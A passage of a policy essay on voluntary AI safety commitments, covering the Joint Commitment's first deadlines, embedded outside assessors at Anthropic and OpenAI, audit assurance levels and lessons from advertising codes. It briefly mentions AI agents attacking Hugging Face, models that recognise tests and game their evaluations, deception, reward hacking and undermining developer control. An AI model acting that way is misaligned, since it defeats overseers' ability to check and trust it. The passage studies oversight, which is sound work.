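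To check whether a company tested a model before its staff used it, an assessor needs to know when the tests ended and when employees first got access. Confirming that a company has not done something is harder. To verify a pause in training, an assessor needs a complete list of the company's computers, because records from one data center cannot rule out a training run in another.

Outsiders can also learn little from test results about the pressure on the people who ran the tests. Duball recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. According to company emails, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. To learn this, an assessor would have needed to read those emails or talk to the employees.

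### The Joint Commitment's first deadlines

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House in September 2026. Each company made four main promises: to adopt internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and to have an independent committee of its board review reports on the controls.

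In early December the companies agreed on the first deadlines with a government task force that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House then published them on X, and Stan lists them:

| Deadline | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor will examine, and when the audit must finish |
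| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls, and how soon |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the standards are |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a problem |

The commitment remains voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. Outsiders can directly check only the roadmap, because it is the only listed item that companies have promised to announce. For the other items, outsiders depend on what each company chooses to disclose.

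The promise of a board review is particularly weak because a company that aims to hold the meeting but fails has still kept the promise. The standards and the meeting also have the same deadline, so a company could adopt its standards the day before the committee meets, leaving almost no record of compliance to review.

An auditor would also need to know exactly who has promised what. The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI, and it is unclear which of the larger company's systems the promise covers.

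The deadline for hiring an auditor may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic pledged in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed with his own pledge on September 12, as Mowshowitz recounted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Both pledges came before the Joint Commitment, and both companies had assessors in place or under contract before the December meeting. The deadline could matter more at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

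### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An external assessor is an outside body that a developer allows to check its models or practices. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, began working inside Anthropic in October with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

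OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit, published detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so its arrangement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected tests and records |
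| Payment | METR has long declined fees from AI developers for its evaluations | No fee, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment |
| Control over publication | Anthropic may require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Published by early December 2026 | An assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | The terms of the pilot |

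Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Publishing this gives OpenAI some reason to agree to reasonable requests and lets readers judge how much the assessors missed.

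Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another pilot, in which a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. In other pilots, METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement resembled contract work, and he cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it is a doubtful example of an independent audit.

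NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Transluce agreed that its access was not comparable. OpenAI said the agreements met its White House commitment, which is plausible because the commitment did not specify a level of access. OpenAI and Transluce have also agreed to plan a broader assessment for early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step toward what Altman promised.

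Restrictions on publishing can matter as much as restrictions on access. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research that the company skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or malicious claims, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

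The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a larger gap. If Transluce found that an unreleased model could cause another attack like the one on Hugging Face, its public report could not include the result. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some directors would know. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for delays before assessors publish a finding. A delay can give engineers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but a long one could keep the finding from the public until after the model's release.

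### What the assessors have found so far

METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives some idea of what internal access adds. For a 2025 review, METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, a draft critique by the company's own stress-testing team, and written answers to its questions. It also interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but found several weaknesses in the reasoning.

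Another review covered the risk that models would automate AI research. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR pointed out that most of Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to work independently had become too easy to settle the question. The company had therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines they had discussed, so an assessor can evidently get a company to correct its account as well as grade it. METR also promised to publish a further review if other changes affected its opinion.

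The limits became clearer in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

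Readers know roughly how much is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning the way critics could check a count of food commercials. METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about what much of the evidence meant, so another expert who saw the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that the public could not have discovered alone. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

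Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate but made the result sound more certain than it was. The wording matters because Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends partly on whether AI is helping to double the pace of progress, though the policy measures that pace differently.

### How much an audit can establish

A clean report is much weaker evidence when the auditor saw little than when the auditor saw nearly everything, yet in either case the developer could say that an independent auditor had found nothing wrong. Suppose one developer in ten has a serious hidden problem and audits never raise false alarms. If an audit finds half of such problems, a developer with a clean report still has about a 5 percent chance of having one. If the audit finds 95 percent of them, the chance is about half a percent.

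*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale that would show this difference. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now runs an institute for AI auditing. The paper defines an audit as rigorous outside checking, with secure access to confidential information, of a developer's safety and security claims and of its practices against relevant standards. The scale has four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside testers already do. At the highest, they would check continuously, with methods that could expose deliberate deception, so that governments could rely on the results to enforce an international agreement.

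By this standard, Transluce's six-week pilot appears to rank near the bottom. METR's work at Anthropic goes further because it is ongoing and gives assessors much wider access. But Anthropic supplies the equipment and many of the records, so METR probably could not detect a determined effort to hide something. The highest level would need tools that auditors do not yet have, such as a reliable way to confirm from outside which computers a company uses to train models.

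If a company promised a particular level of audit, rather than just an audit, outsiders could compare it with its rivals. But the levels describe how thoroughly the auditor checked, not how safe the company is. Even after the most thorough audit, an auditor who checked a company only against its own framework could be nearly certain that the company had followed the framework, but the framework itself could be weak.

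The terms of access also affect how credible a report is. More than 100 researchers and others, including Brundage, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to give assessors the same access as highly privileged employees and let them speak directly with staff and directors. They also said that assessors should not take payment that depends on their findings, and that companies should not retaliate against them for unwelcome ones. Each company should have several assessors with different expertise, limit the time spent on redactions, and redact only to protect specific interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. OpenAI meets the condition of having several assessors, but its agreement with Transluce provides much less access than the signatories asked for.

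### Objections to outside audits

Developers have legitimate secrets. If an auditor published a new training method, competitors could use it to build dangerous models sooner, as Anthropic feared when it redacted METR's evidence. But a company can give the same reason for hiding something that is only embarrassing. If the company gives the full report to an independent board committee, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Transluce's, at least some people outside management can compare it with the redacted version. An expiry date on redactions would also help, since a training method that is secret today may be common knowledge in a year.

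Auditors can also make a company less secure. Each person with access to a model's weights could leak them, and an auditor's laptop may be easier to attack than the developer's servers. OpenAI provides the devices that Transluce's staff use on site and must approve each staff member. These measures lower the risk, but the approval requirement could let a company turn away its toughest critics. Transluce's agreement lists security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as matters for screening, which makes an arbitrary refusal somewhat harder to defend.

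Qualified auditors are scarce. METR now has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also drew on non-public information from Google and Meta. If METR overlooked a type of danger, it could miss it at several companies at once. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

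Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with Accenture, the consulting firm that ran the first check of the EU Pledge. Both get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Big consulting firms could supply many more auditors, but the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions exclude organizations that do other significant business with the developer, which may rule out several of these firms.

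The most serious objection is that developers choose their own auditors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR.

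Amodei had compared the arrangement to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic can end METR's access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes that the company cannot veto METR's reports. That is a protection once the work has begun, but it does not guarantee that METR will be invited back. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's reasoning is evidence that it has been willing to disagree, but the pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat suggests that changing who selects and pays auditors is safer than relying on their character.

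### Rewriting one promise

The December promise to "hire an external auditor" would be much easier to check if it included eight more terms. The wording and numbers below are illustrative.

| Added term | Gap it closes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: The auditor will examine the company's most capable models, including those only its staff use, and its testing, monitoring and security practices. | The auditor might see only released models. | More staff time, and more people who know the company's secrets |
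| Trigger: An audit will start when staff begin using a model that outperforms all the company's earlier models on a published set of tests, and at least every six months. | The company could wait until release. | Audits of some models that pose no new danger |
| Measure: For each promise in the safety framework, the auditor will report "kept", "broken" or "could not tell", with reasons. | A vague report could make almost any conduct sound acceptable. | Less room for judgment, and possible legal trouble if the answer is "broken" |
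| Deadline: The auditor will deliver the report to the board within 60 days of the start. | The audit might never finish. | Some questions left unanswered |
| Evidence: The company will keep the tested model versions, test results and monitoring records for three years. | The company could delete records before anyone checked them. | Storage, and a larger target for thieves |
| Selection and payment: An independent body will choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee from a fund that all signatories support. | An auditor might please the company to keep the contract. | Less control over who sees confidential information, and a new body to run |
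| Publication: The company will publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove only details that would harm security, privacy or trade secrets, and the auditor will explain how the removals affect the conclusions. | The findings could stay private. | Embarrassment, and some help to competitors |
| Notice: The company will announce any change to these terms 90 days before it takes effect, and audits already under way will finish under the old terms. | The company could rewrite the promise just before breaking it. | Slower correction of mistakes in the terms |

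The trigger uses test results because a threshold based on computing power could miss some capable models. Tests that have become too easy could also miss them, so the independent body would need to replace old tests. The six-month minimum is a safeguard in case the body does not replace them soon enough.

Suppose a company's staff begin using a new model on March 1, 2027. The auditor would have until April 30 to report to the board, and the company would have to publish the report by May 30. If the company decided the terms were too strict and announced a change on March 15, the change would take effect on June 13, two weeks after the report was due. On May 31, anyone could look for the report and see whether the company had kept its promise. Under the December wording, an outsider could at most confirm that the company had hired someone.

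Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to outside audits. An audit by six people over two months takes one person-year of work. At $500,000 per person-year, each audit would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.005 percent of its revenue. But if all six signatories needed four audits a year, the audits would occupy 24 qualified people full time. Company staff who answer the auditors' questions would also have less time for other work, including safety research.

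Company lawyers would probably resist the measure most, because a published finding that a company broke its framework could help a prosecutor show that the company had misled the public. A company might then weaken its framework so that it could always earn a "kept". To discourage this, the auditor could also judge whether each promise is strict enough for the danger it addresses, although that requires more expertise and leaves more room for disagreement.

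A single company could adopt most of these terms immediately, but the shared fund and the independent body would need the other signatories to cooperate. Until those exist, the independent board committee that the Joint Commitment already calls for could choose the auditor and set the fee. The company would still pay, but the managers whose decisions are under review would no longer choose the auditor.

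## What the advertising record predicts for AI developers

The evidence from advertising codes suggests six predictions about AI pledges. Each rests on one mechanism, and developers' conduct over the next few years could prove the prediction wrong.

| Prediction | Mechanism | What would count against it | AI record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will report keeping most of the promises they wrote. | Companies choose terms they can meet. | Developers often report breaking their own terms. | Partly supported, though Anthropic has admitted some failures |
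| Shortfalls will be most common where outsiders cannot look. | Companies run little risk of getting caught. | Auditors with full access find that companies keep hidden promises as often as public ones. | Too little evidence |
| Risky activity will move to uses the promises do not cover. | Companies displace what they have agreed to restrict. | Uncovered uses grow no faster at signatories than at other companies. | Untested |
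| Developers will tighten terms when a law looks likely. | Companies try to forestall the law. | Terms tighten just as often when no law is likely. | Some support, from timing alone |
| Developers will loosen terms that put them behind rivals. | Competition makes restraint expensive. | Companies keep a costly promise while a rival gains. | Supported at four developers |
| Developers will keep dated, specific promises more often than vague ones. | Anyone can prove a failure. | Companies neglect both kinds equally often. | Weak support, from few cases |

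The prediction about rivals has the best support, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pause pledges. Google had also promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after employees protested against a military project, as Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. It dropped that promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. The advertising record supports the prediction less. The cigarette companies dismantled their code's enforcement, but the main food pledges became stricter.

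Wang and colleagues gave their lowest scores for securing model weights, which outsiders cannot inspect. This evidence on hidden conduct is weaker than it looks, because the study relied on public documents and would have given low scores even if companies had kept every promise. Assessors with internal access could test the prediction properly.

Nobody has shown displacement in AI either. Developers use powerful models internally before releasing them, but they would probably do so without a pledge. If companies that promised to test models before release then began using them internally for longer beforehand, while other companies did not, that would resemble British food companies moving commercials to adult programs. To check, researchers would need to know when staff first used each model, which companies normally keep secret.

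The timing of recent revisions gives some support to the prediction about legal threats. The Joint Commitment had no deadlines in September 2026. The companies accepted the first ones in December, when Congress had three frontier AI bills before it and party control was about to change. But Anthropic replaced its central pause promise in February 2026, a month after California's SB 53 took effect. That law does not require developers to make a pause pledge. Legal pressure may therefore tighten only the terms that legislators care about.

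Of the thirteen companies that still owed a safety framework after the Seoul summit, six finished one by the deadline. That is a modest success rate for a promise with a deadline, and no comparable rate exists for vague promises. Simple comparisons will also be unfair to promises with deadlines, because it is obvious when a company misses one, and almost nothing a company does would clearly break a vague promise.

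The newest pledge offers a better test. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* on December 4, 2026 that several developers had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad principles for "human-centred" AI. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, which must also meet the Joint Commitment's deadlines on December 31. Researchers could compare what these four companies do under each pledge, though they would have to allow for some promises being harder to keep than others.

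### Why AI pledges may work less well

Some AI models can recognize a test and behave differently during it, whereas a cereal contains the same amount of sugar whether or not anyone measures it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of overseeing AI, from rules on sentencing software to frontier developers' voluntary commitments. Rost argues that disclosure can fix the oversight of simple systems but not of a model that games its own evaluation, even if the overseer has the model's weights and training records. Rost acknowledges two limits of the comparison. One person did all the ratings, and the voluntary commitments combined highly capable models with the weakest institutions, so either the models' capability or the weak institutions could explain the commitments' poor results.

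AI also changes much faster than food. Members of the American food initiative (CFBAI) took about seven years to fully implement uniform nutrition criteria. At that pace, the companies that made the first joint AI pledge in 2023 would not have common standards until around 2030. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) points out that rules designed for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) predicts that any limits developers agree on now will need revision within a year or two. Frequent revision keeps terms relevant but also gives developers more chances to loosen them.

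Rivalry probably also weakens pledges more in AI than in advertising. If every cereal company advertises less to children, each saves money and may lose few customers to the others. A developer that delays a model loses revenue, and it may fall further behind if a rival's model speeds up the rival's research. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through internal tests of its 2024 model GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

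Some safety frameworks may make this pressure worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. One careless release can then make the next dangerous model appear to add little risk, so standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

The largest difference between advertising and AI pledges is how much harm a single breach can do. A food company that keeps its promise 98 percent of the time withholds 98 percent of the restricted commercials, and the few it airs do little harm. If AI developers together make 50 decisions a year that their promises cover, and keep their promises in 98 percent of those decisions, they commit one breach a year on average. If each breach has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster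 within ten years is about 65 percent.

Other dangerous industries have improved by learning from disasters. Wildeford gives the example of Pennsylvania, which passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapsed in the town of Austin in 1911 and killed 78 people. An AI disaster could be too large or too hard to reverse for anyone to learn from it in this way.

### Why they may work better

Only about a dozen companies develop frontier models, by Thomas's estimate, while the brokerage regulator FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms. A small group can more easily agree on terms and notice who has broken them. But the food pledges had problems even though CFBAI had only 21 participants in 2024. Thomas also warns that each AI developer has unusual political and cultural influence, which could make these companies harder to discipline.

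Leaders of AI companies often say they fear what they are building. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had each published a plan for regulation. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about the federal government's role. Food companies, by contrast, lobbied against the nutrition principles that US agencies proposed in 2011.

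However, a company gives up much less by calling for rules that also bind its rivals than by restraining itself alone, and established companies may benefit from rules that newcomers find hard to meet. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, warns against locking in a system that favors a few incumbents. Thomas is less worried because compliance would cost little compared with the billions that developers spend on computing.

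Employees can also influence companies, but that influence can fade, as it did at Google. Employee protests helped produce the company's promise on weapons in 2018. After Google won a share of a large Israeli government contract in 2021, it dismissed employees who protested against the work, and by 2025 it had dropped the promise.

Customers give developers another reason to take care. A child who sees a candy commercial may well want the candy, but a business that buys an AI agent does not want it to delete files or leak data. This incentive protects the buyer better than it protects anyone else, because the buyer may be satisfied with an agent that finishes its task by breaking into a stranger's computer.

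Some AI accidents would also hurt the developer, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Chemical accidents likewise hurt the members of Responsible Care, who did better on accidents than on emissions. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses a valuable asset, and OpenAI faces lawsuits over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The incentive to prevent accidents is weakest for the worst disasters. If a model caused $10 trillion in damage to others and its developer was worth $1 trillion, the developer's owners could lose at most a tenth of that amount.

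### Which promises resemble an advertising restriction

Food, alcohol and tobacco codes may be unusually hard tests of self-regulation. Public health officials want people, or at least children, to consume less of these products, so a fully successful code would reduce the signatories' sales.

A promise to withhold a model has the same problem, so the advertising record is a good guide to it. A promise to protect model weights is different, because the company already wants to keep thieves out. RAND studied seven American compliance systems for lessons on AI security, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, which are closer comparisons than food advertising. RAND still noted doubts that self-regulation is adequate for AI security. One reason for doubt is that a developer bears only part of the harm if a thief uses its model to attack other people.

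A promise to test AI models partly serves a developer's interests and partly conflicts with them. Tests reveal faults that would annoy customers, but keeping the promise means delaying a release when a bad result calls for it. The advertising record therefore suggests that developers will run tests fairly willingly but interpret bad results leniently.

OpenAI's recent conduct is mixed evidence on whether voluntary pledges change behavior. It read its framework narrowly when critics said GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards, but slowed Astra down after the Hugging Face attack and worrying test results.

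The lessons researchers draw depend partly on which industries they study. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) concluded that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety. They studied aviation and nuclear power, two industries in which industry groups had been key to improving safety. Such cases can show how self-regulation succeeds, but not how often it does. Studies of advertising may have the opposite bias if public health researchers mostly examine codes they already distrust.

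A neutral sample of self-governance efforts would be hard to assemble. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found that such efforts are rare, mainly because there are few powerful technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. Its author judged only seven cases somewhat similar to AI, and thought the search had probably missed industries where self-governance developed gradually.

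### Pledges as drafts for later law

The best argument for voluntary commitments may be that they let companies try out rules before legislators impose them. Wildeford points to safety practices that airlines adopted through industry associations and that later became the basis for federal regulations. Trying out a rule can show that it is workable and help legislators avoid a bad one. Voluntary commitments can also affect lawsuits before any new law exists, because courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. A developer that ignores a common safety practice may therefore be easier to sue.

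*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation on its own would probably not be enough for frontier models but could build the infrastructure that formal regulation needs. The 2023 White House commitments were explicitly temporary, and Wang and colleagues note that the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The predicted shift from pledges to law has already begun. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and by January 2026 California required large developers to have one. That took little more than two years, which weakens the objection that AI moves too fast for pledges to become law.

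But the companies' drafts were weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. California's legislators could therefore have required three times the median score using only commitments that at least one company had already put in writing. Instead, they let each developer choose most of its own terms.

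The law professor Aram Gavoor makes a more ambitious case for self-regulation in *Governing AI Without Agencies*. Congress is slow, and recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies, so Gavoor expects industry bodies to do much of the regulating in the near term. The stronger bodies would write enforceable rules, audit companies and punish violations. The government could support them through its purchasing, and Congress could later turn their rules into law.

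Gavoor also acknowledges that companies have a motive to keep the draft from becoming law. In a passage that City Journal quotes with approval, he writes that they adopt voluntary governance "in part to stave off federal or state intervention." Whether they succeed depends largely on whether legislators keep working on a bill after companies sign.

Commentators are divided on the Joint Commitment. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomed it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Wheeler's *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) objected that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the commitment needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to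 succeed.

Organizations that run self-regulation also ask companies for more than a promise. BBB National Programs, whose Children's Advertising Review Unit polices advertising to children, was considering a similar role in AI when it published *Industry Self-Regulation: Part of the Solution for Governing Generative AI*. Its *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes between voluntarily showing a model to the government and being accountable for it. BBB National Programs says accountability usually requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare a company's conduct with its commitments.

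A mathematical model of an AI race also supports voluntary commitments if they are enforced. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) found that punishing all risk-taking could do more harm than good. Outcomes were better when developers could choose whether to make a binding safety agreement, and other developers or an institution punished those who broke it. The model therefore does not support unenforced promises such as the Joint Commitment, which has no penalties.

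American finance shows how a private system can gain public enforcement over time. The Cato Institute describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gradually took more control over the industry's own regulators, as it moved from "holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room." The SEC could do this because Congress had given it authority over them. AI developers have no equivalent federal regulator, although all three of the main bills in Congress would create one.
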